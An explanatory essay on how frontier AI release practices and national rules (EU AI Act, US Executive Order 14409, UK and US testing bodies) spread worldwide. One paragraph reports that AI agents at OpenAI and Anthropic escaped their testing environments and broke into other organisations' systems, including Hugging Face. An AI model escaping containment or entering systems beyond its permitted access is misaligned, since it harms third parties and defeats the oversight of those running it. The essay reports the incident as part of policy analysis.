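# How national AI safety practices become global standards through control of model access and release

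## How frontier AI models are released, tested and supplied across borders

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems that are among the most capable when they are released. They write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, most of them American, build these models and supply them worldwide over the internet.

A customer abroad therefore depends on decisions made by the developer and its government. For example, a freight company in São Paulo might use software that sends customs papers to an American model and gets finished declarations back. The company has no copy of the model. If the developer in San Francisco tightens a filter overnight, some requests that used to work will fail. If officials in Washington order the developer to stop serving foreigners, the company can lose the service entirely, as users of two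 models from the American developer Anthropic did in June 2026.

### Where the models come from and how they reach users

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that trains and runs frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Latecomers struggle to catch up because the cost of working at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, a figure taken from Californian law. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below that threshold. Nearly every government therefore has to deal with models from companies that, in the paper's words,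 it "cannot license or tax".

How much control a developer keeps after release depends on how it supplies the model. Under hosted access, the model's files stay on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. The customer's software sends a request to the model in a data centre and receives the answer. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can replace the model with another version, change the filters around it, close a customer's account or shut the service down. Most leading American models reach their users this way.

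The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in releasing such models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the files take up 2.8 terabytes, so running it in practice requires owning or renting a cluster of AI chips. But once the São Paulo company or a Brazilian cloud provider has the files, no order from Beijing or Washington can delete them. The developer's government can still block the release of the next version, a risk that Woodward and Rogoyski raise for countries that treat Chinese models as insurance against American ones.

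Open-weight models are also harder to repair. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, the developer of a hosted model can block it for all customers at once. If the weights have been published, the flaw remains in each copy until its holder chooses to update it, and holders can remove the safeguards themselves. Some of these models are also quite capable. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

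### Three public bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing body in the US Department of Commerce. Under agreements with developers, it examines models before and after release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also has a diplomatic task, which is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That page uses the body's new name, which follows a September 2026 order from President Trump. The order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes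 confusion among federal agencies* (2026), but CAISI is still the more familiar name.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a British government department and has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also tests models before release by agreement and has no legal power to make a company hand one over, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). In October, the Trump administration dropped its request that developers hold models back from the British, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times carried in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

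The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these powers as meant for cases where technical talks with the developer fall short. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that they cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

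Legal power over AI developers does not always bring access to their models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, observes that developers hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. UK AISI, which has no power to penalise developers, has gained access more easily. The term "voluntary" should also be used with care in the American case, because CAISI belongs to the same department that issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

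### The steps of a release

Developers usually release a leading hosted model in roughly the following steps, though details differ between developers and no law sets a single sequence.

A developer starts the release process by testing what the model could do if people misused it or if it acted on its own. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the main worries as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. One test of hacking ability measures how far the model gets through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while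 the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability, so an ordinary customer would have met more refusals.

What the developer does with such a result depends mostly on its own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it will respond to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine are American, the others are from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, and none is Chinese. The developer sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. CAISI and UK AISI can advise, and the AI Office can demand an evaluation of its own. Developers themselves concede, as RUSI notes, that many tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task and that scores change with the software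 around the model. The freight company in São Paulo notices nothing at this stage, but a delayed or cancelled release would affect it later.

Next the developer adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests and installs classifiers, smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Specialists then try to break these safeguards. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI for this testing. Marta Granados Hernández writes in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. If that account is right, a British test changed the product that customers in Brazil received without any Brazilian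 authority taking part.

The developer has the final say on safeguards almost everywhere, though in the EU the AI Office can require more. Users abroad encounter these safeguards when a model refuses a request, and they are also exposed to whatever the developer failed to block. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce such material, which can then appear in any country the model reaches.

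Developers release some models to trusted partners before the public. Staged release dates back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in phases, saying this would give people time to assess it. In 2026 the practice has become more formal, with tiers of access. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme for security researchers. Granados Hernández writes that UK AISI was the only tester outside the United States to get early access to Mythos to judge its safety.

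The developer chooses the partners at this step, but the US government has a growing role in the choice. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary preview that gives the government access before every other partner. The order uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers, and the White House has not published the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve who may buy their most advanced systems. The company in São Paulo sees an announcement of a model it cannot get, and it may fix its security holes later than a competitor on the list. RUSI objects that nobody has published criteria for these tiers or given those outside them a way to appeal.

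A model becomes generally available when ordinary customers can sign up. The developer picks the date, the price and the countries it will serve. How a government can intervene depends on where it is. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model in the EU, while the developer's home government can act on the developer itself and so affect all its customers. An EU restriction affects a user in Brazil only if the developer responds by changing the model for everyone.

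Developers keep changing their models after release. They retire old versions, loosen filters that annoy customers and tighten others after an incident. When Anthropic restored the more widely used of its two suspended models in July 2026, it added tighter guardrails. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that an official order can remove a hosted model at any time without notice, usually leaving customers with no claim under the contract. They also stress that companies' continuity plans had not prepared for this, because the supplier has not failed and cannot fix the problem. Smaller changes are harder to trace. A user in São Paulo who sees a new refusal cannot tell whether it came from the developer's own policy, a finding by UK AISI, a demand from the EU or a phone call from the US government.

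### Standards in law and standards in practice

A de jure standard is a rule that a public authority can enforce. A de facto standard is one that companies follow in a country even though nobody there requires them to. Suppose the EU's AI Office requires a developer to test a model for a certain risk, and the developer then releases the same model in Brazil. Brazilian users get the European standard de facto. If Brazil's congress later writes the same test into law, the standard has spread de jure, and a Brazilian authority can enforce it even if the developer no longer wants to run the test.

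For most countries, practice currently matters more than binding law. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which range from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The paper also cites accounts in which voluntary commitments gradually become market expectations that work much like regulation. UK AISI's plans fit that pattern. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to mandate requirements but hopes that shared good practice will later inform formal standards.

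If a developer offers the same safeguards in Brazil, Germany and the United States, those safeguards are a common standard in practice, but the cause may be European law, American pressure, the developer's own judgement or the convenience of running one version. Uniform treatment alone does not show which. Cases where one of these factors changed and the others did not provide better evidence.

Observers disagree about which of these causes matters most. Those who expect a Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, think developers will meet the demands of the largest strict market and apply them everywhere, because separate versions cost too much. Others think the power lies with the developers' home government, above all the US government, which can order a company to test, delay or withdraw a model worldwide. A third group credits the developers, because governments copy their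 existing safety frameworks and release practices into law. Sceptics doubt that any country's practice will become the global standard, because each restriction gives the countries it shuts out a reason to turn to open-weight models or build their own.

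## The case that the largest markets set the standard

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term Brussels Effect. Her paper *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argued that the EU can shape the rules for much of the world economy without treaties or other governments' cooperation. The EU regulates its own market, and companies that want to sell there adapt their products. Many then sell the adapted product everywhere because that costs less than making two versions. The freight company in São Paulo could therefore receive a model that meets European rules even though no Brazilian law requires it.

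In an older American case, California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers could not ignore a market of that size. Researchers call the spread of such rules the California Effect. Carmakers that already meet the strict standard also have a reason to lobby for it elsewhere, because they gain when their rivals have to meet it.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to AI in detail. They cite Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, who found stricter car-emission standards in countries with more multinational companies and more imports. This fits the theory, though open economies may also want cleaner air for other reasons. Siegmann and Anderljung add that company lobbying has often spread American and Californian rules, but they knew of only one EU rule that had spread this way,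 a corporate environmental management scheme.

### Bradford's five conditions

Under Bradford's theory, an EU rule that fails any of five conditions will probably not spread beyond Europe.

The market has to be large enough that companies lose more by leaving than by complying. In an interview for Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford said that few companies can afford to abandon trade with Europe and its more than 500 million relatively wealthy consumers. (Without Britain, the EU has about 450 million people.) When the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018, some American newspapers blocked European readers, who brought in little money. The large online platforms stayed and changed their practices. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the absolute size of the EU market affects whether a company stays, while its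 size relative to the company's other markets affects whether the company offers the European version elsewhere.

A government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning experts who can write workable rules and officials who can punish companies that break them. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* says that penalties on this scale got the attention of company boards. Capacity can also make compliance cheaper, since clear rules cost companies less to follow than vague ones. Customers abroad may also take EU compliance as a sign of quality.

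For a large market's rules to set the standard, they have to be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respect. The EU's directive on hazardous substances restricts lead and other materials in electrical goods. A manufacturer can sell a computer with lead-free solder in a country that permits lead, but it generally cannot sell the leaded version in the EU. If it wants to sell a single product in both markets, it has to follow the stricter rule. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, China later used the directive as a model for its own law, so a de jure effect followed as well.

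Bradford's fourth condition is that the people or things being regulated cannot easily leave, which economists call inelasticity. Investors can move their money to another country to avoid a burdensome rule, but consumers mostly stay where they live. A company that serves people in Europe cannot escape the GDPR by moving its head office from Dublin to Singapore. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this legal reach across borders as a separate kind of Brussels Effect. The distinction matters because the company must legally protect its European users but can choose whether to give users in Singapore the same protection. Siegmann and Anderljung also apply the condition to customers outside the EU. If many of them would switch to a competitor once the product became more expensive or less useful, the company has a reason to keep a non-compliant version for them.

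Finally, the product has to be hard to divide. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes a product as non-divisible when separate versions would cost so much that the company does better to apply the EU standard everywhere. The Brussels Times notes that many multinationals responded to the GDPR by running one set of privacy practices, because separate rules for each country were harder to manage. How hard a product is to divide depends largely on when in development the versions start to differ. If a European safety rule forces the maker of a medical device to redesign its main sensor, two versions mean two designs, two sets of tests and two supply chains. If the rule only requires a warning label, the maker can add it to the European boxes at the end of production.

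### Leave, make two versions or sell one

A company that faces a new EU rule can leave the EU market, sell a compliant version in the EU and another version elsewhere, or sell the compliant version everywhere. Only the last choice produces a de facto Brussels Effect. Siegmann and Anderljung present these options as a decision tree in which the company first decides whether to stay in the EU market and then whether to split its product, although in practice it will consider both questions together.

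In a hypothetical example, a company that has decided to stay in the EU earns 8 billion a year from customers elsewhere. Maintaining a second, non-compliant version for those customers would cost 100 million a year. If the company sells them the compliant version instead, it loses some revenue because the product is slower, more expensive or more restricted.

| Revenue lost outside the EU | Cost of selling one version | Cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
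|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 100 million | One version |
| 2% | 160 million | 100 million | Two versions |

The break-even point is 100 million divided by 8 billion, or 1.25 per cent. Below that loss the company does better with one version. (The sum treats lost revenue as lost profit. A company that also saves money on the sales it loses could accept a somewhat larger drop.)

Changes in these figures can reverse the result. If the company's revenue outside the EU doubles to 16 billion and a second version still costs 100 million, the break-even point falls to 0.625 per cent. Fast growth in America and Asia therefore weakens Europe's influence over a company even when its European sales hold steady. But if a second version required a separate training run and cost 1 billion, the company would accept a loss of up to 12.5 per cent of its original 8 billion before making one. If foreign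 customers preferred the compliant version, the company would have no reason to make another.

The initial cost of complying is not part of this comparison. The Commission estimated that its draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17 per cent. These costs might persuade a company to leave the EU. But once it has paid for a risk assessment to sell there, the same assessment covers the product in Brazil at almost no extra cost, so the company only needs to count what compliance would cost it among customers abroad.

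### How the theory applies to frontier models

European leaders wanted this outcome for AI from the start. Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for a GDPR for AI in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Siegmann and Anderljung studied that draft, which contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, before ChatGPT existed. They expected the clearest de facto effect in "high-risk" products such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought the effect might extend to large general models if complying required fundamental changes to them. A developer might also, they noted, build European requirements into its model so that other companies' products based on it would comply by default. They also recognized that lawmakers might add duties for such models before the Act passed.

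The EU's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of these models must address, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as the weapons, hacking and autonomy risks that developers already test for. The developers have to test a model against attempts to misuse it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

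These duties fit the theory better than much of the rest of the Act does. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon examines the model itself, so the result holds in every country. A developer that has trained a model to refuse such requests would gain very little by training another without the refusals for Brazil, since few paying customers would miss them. By contrast, a developer can comply with the rule that a chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine by adding a notice for European users alone, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected only a weak effect from rules of this type. Developers can also vary some frontier safeguards by country more easily than the model's training, especially the filters around a hosted model and the date of its release.

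The Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. A developer that signs it commits to writing a safety framework, evaluating its models for the main risks, deciding in advance what level of risk it will accept, and reporting to the AI Office on each model it puts on the market.

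Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in some other way. The page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025.

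Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign and complained that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. The large Chinese developers are also missing from the list, and TechInformed noted when the first signatures came in that no Chinese company had signed.

This record supports the first step of the decision tree. Most of the leading American developers chose to stay in the EU and follow its preferred route to compliance. xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach" but still accepted the part about catastrophic risk, which suggests that developers consider the safety chapter a small burden relative to the value of access to the EU market. The burden may be small because they were already doing much of what the chapter requires, in which case the EU would have written down existing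 practice without changing it. The signatures do not show whether the EU changed what developers do.

A company can also stay in the EU, break the rules and hope that nobody acts, an option the decision tree leaves out. The fines, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million according to The Next Web, are meant to deter this. Suppose the company in the illustration earns 2 billion in the EU on top of its 8 billion elsewhere. The maximum fine would be 300 million, or 15 per cent of its EU revenue. But if its lawyers put the chance of such a fine at one in ten, the expected cost would be only 30 million, and the company might risk it. So the theory depends heavily on whether the AI Office uses its powers.

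The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could only deal with developers informally until 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then it has moved fairly quickly. According to Mätzler, it sent its first formal requests for information that month, with additional questions for the developers of systemic-risk models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

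In those incidents, which happened over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October the Commission asked both companies about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg story that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

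The legal dispute in this case matters a great deal for the Brussels Effect because it affects how early in a model's development EU rules apply. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far. If it does, a European regulator will have a say in how a developer runs its tests in San Francisco, long before there is a product to sell. A developer can hardly take separate laboratory precautions for models that will reach Europe and models that won't, so those precautions would protect everyone. If the exemption holds, the EU's influence begins much later, when the model is close to the market and the developer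 can vary more of what it offers from one market to another.

### Delays and amendments to the Act

Critics of the Brussels Effect can point out that the EU has already retreated from parts of its own law. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (HaystackID, *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, 2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before enforcement of the general-purpose rules began (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2028, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). According to the same report, only eight member states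 had named their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) replies that the amendment does not suspend the Act and leaves the rules on general-purpose models in place. This is a good answer for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises their developers directly, which limits the harm from slow national authorities, and enforcement started on the planned date. The amendment also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children or explicit images of people without their consent.

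The delay is a bigger problem for the wider theory because it applies to the high-risk systems, where Siegmann and Anderljung predicted the clearest effect. Nobody can test that prediction properly before 2028. The delay also gives companies a reason to wait and lobby before they redesign a product. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect AI Act Inspires Few Copycats* reports that few countries have copied the Act, but a de facto effect does not depend on other countries passing similar laws.

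### American political pressure

The Trump administration's policy is to defend American technology companies against foreign rules, and doing so is one of CAISI's official tasks. The president threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google, according to The Next Web. Tariffs fall on European carmakers and chemical firms that have nothing to do with AI, so the Commission may decide that fining an American developer would cost Europe more than it gains. In Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect, strict rules require political will as well as regulatory capacity, and a trade threat can weaken that will.

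The Commission has so far carried on, sending its requests to two of the most prominent American developers despite the threat. If the Bloomberg report is correct, it is preparing to go further. American politics has also shifted, with Democrats winning both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU now hopes for a global agreement on AI. But a request for information requires little of a developer and gives Washington little reason to retaliate. The AI Office has yet to fine a frontier developer or withdraw a model over an American objection.

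The push for a global agreement also fits the theory poorly. Bradford originally claimed that the EU does not need international institutions to spread its rules, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. European officials may doubt that market access alone will be enough for frontier AI, although they could simply want both.

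Even without foreign pressure, the EU has limited capacity to enforce the AI Act. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In an open letter supported by two members of the Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three civil society groups therefore asked the EU to build the means to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. A regulator that cannot check these claims will find it hard to punish a developer that complies only on paper.

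### Leicht's critique

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, rejects the strategy as a whole. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that countries without frontier developers cannot expect to constrain the companies that build the models in the United States and China. But Leicht accepts the basic mechanism. If a developer has to change how it builds a model to enter a vital market, and cannot afford a separate model for that market, the market's rules govern development. Leicht even calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool".

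Leicht expects a developer that finds a requirement too burdensome to appeal to the US government and use its own economic weight to get around it. The rules would then bind developers only while they were easy to follow. Leicht also questions whether the EU's rules add much transparency beyond SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, given the effort that went into them.

Leicht argues that using a consumer market to influence companies abroad "works best the first time you try it". Officials worked out the GDPR at a technical level while few politicians elsewhere were paying attention. By the time opposition formed, companies had built their compliance departments and the law was hard to dislodge. AI has been a major political issue from the beginning, so each new European rule meets resistance before companies have adapted to it. Leicht adds that campaigners made this worse by announcing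 their plan to constrain American developers from outside. American opponents of safety rules can now dismiss those rules as European.

One reply is that Leicht's conclusion covers too many countries. Norway or Chile could not move a frontier developer by threatening to close its market, but the EU is far larger, and Bradford's theory does not require it to have leading companies of its own. The GDPR changed the practices of American platforms that had no European rivals of similar size. The timing of the signatures also counts against Leicht. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could have refused to sign the safety chapter, as Meta did, but they all signed it in 2025, when the Trump administration was in office and AI was already a prominent political issue.

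Leicht can answer that signing was easy because no one could yet enforce the Act. The essay dates from January 2026, seven months before the AI Office gained its powers, and later events have weakened but not refuted its claim that substantial enforcement is unrealistic. The real test would be an order that costs a developer serious money or delays an important model, followed by a complaint to Washington. If the Commission then upheld the order and the developer changed the model for all its customers, Leicht would be wrong about the EU. If the Commission backed down, the Code would still be useful as a description of good practice but would have little force of its own.

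In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggests that countries instead bargain for access by building data centres for American developers and asking in return for the same models at the same time as American customers. A developer with billions invested in such a country would have its own reasons to lobby Washington against export restrictions. This might suit Brazil better than copying the EU, since Brazil has a smaller market but could offer land and electricity. But such a deal would secure access to the models without giving Brazilian authorities any say in how developers test them.

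These bargains are also vulnerable to American pressure. Leicht prefers deals with companies because Washington can go back on a government deal over an unrelated dispute. Leicht's example is Britain's technology agreement with the United States. In December 2025, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI later withdrew from a data centre project linked to the deal, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

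## The case that the developers' home government sets the standard

A different account of how one country's practice spreads starts from Washington's power to upset such bargains. A foreign regulator usually gets involved when the developer offers a model for sale. The developer's home government can step in earlier, while the model is still on the developer's own machines and no customer has seen it. If American officials delay a release by two weeks, the freight company in São Paulo has to wait, and so do companies in Germany, even if the model already meets every requirement of the EU's AI Act.

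### Location and secret knowledge

OpenAI set out much of this case in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), its blueprint for federal legislation. The company argues that democratic governments, rather than any single company or interest group, should decide how fast AI develops. It considers the United States "particularly well positioned" to shape global governance because the federal government has resources that no private company can replicate. These include classified intelligence, secure computers, and experts in defence against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

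Secret knowledge matters because no one can judge how dangerous a model is from a test score alone. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software that runs a power grid. The danger depends on whether hostile states already know of the flaw, how quickly the grid's operators can repair it and how many attackers could have found it without help. An intelligence agency may know these things, but the developer mostly does not, and a regulator in Brasília probably doesn't either.

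OpenAI compares the government with companies, though, and leaves out other governments. Britain has intelligence agencies too, and UK AISI tests frontier models. Secret knowledge is therefore a reason for a government that has it to test models, but not necessarily the American government. The case for Washington rests more on location, because the developers' offices and staff are mostly in the United States and American officials can give them orders that British officials cannot.

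Supporters of this view disagree about how much power the home government should have. OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models once CAISI has the staff to do it. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release without penalty. OpenAI has an interest in this design, which would leave the final decision with the developer and replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal law.

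Anthropic would go further and let the government block the deployment of dangerous models, according to 高's (2026) Yicai article, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* Both companies want the American government to examine models before foreign customers get them.

The White House's stated concern is security, and it does not claim to be setting a standard for the world. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration believes a slow release gives American intelligence agencies time to find threats before criminals and hostile governments get the technology.

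### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed the order that organises this early access. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework for developers.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", in practice its ability to hack. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director has to consult other officials but no foreign government. The definition doesn't consider whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, which developers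 also test.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together, aiming to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though many news reports describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer hands a model to the government on 1 March and uses the full period, the first partners get it on 31 March. The order does not limit how long the partners have the model to themselves, so the public might get it in April or in September. The company in São Paulo could easily wait longer during the partner stage than during the 30 days.

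The order is also almost entirely about American users. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It has no equivalent provision for hospitals in other countries, which may run the same software with the same flaws.

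A further clause states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves all the powers federal agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. A developer can therefore decline the preview without violating the order and still receive an export directive the next day.

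### CAISI's testing agreements

The government was testing models well before the order. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under the Biden administration, and has since renegotiated them to reflect Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST, which houses CAISI, announced that the agreements allow testing in classified facilities and that evaluators from across government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists.

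These agreements give the United States an advantage that no market rule provides, because its officials can learn what a model can do months before a foreign regulator knows it exists.

The order moved some of this work away from CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the benchmark, and the Commerce Department is only one of several bodies they consult. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A pause like this hurts foreign governments more than American ones, because the Pentagon can still ask for the results, while a ministry in Brazil that used the public reports has to find another source.

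### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House had intervened in model access even before the order. In April 2026 it opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026).

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but the administration asked for a staggered launch after two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, raised concerns. On 26 June OpenAI released a limited preview to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

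OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". TechSpot, citing The Information, reports that the administration went further and approved customers case by case. OpenAI argued in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and "global partners" who need them.

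CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had been cleared to release GPT-5.6, and the model went on general release two days later. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also reports the White House's denial. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

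The delay is unusually good evidence for the power of the home government. Customers in every country waited 13 more days after the American government made a request, and the other possible causes do not explain the wait. OpenAI wanted a general launch and had concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. No European rule required a delay, and the AI Office could not yet use its enforcement powers.

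The episode is weaker evidence that Washington sets a safety standard. OpenAI had installed its safeguards before the preview began, and it said it would use feedback from the preview partly to reduce unnecessary refusals. Neither OpenAI nor the government has described any change to the model resulting from CAISI's extra tests. If there was none, users in São Paulo got the same product they would have had in June, only later. The delay could still have helped them if the first partners used the time to fix software that Brazilian companies also depend on.

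### Who picks the trusted partners

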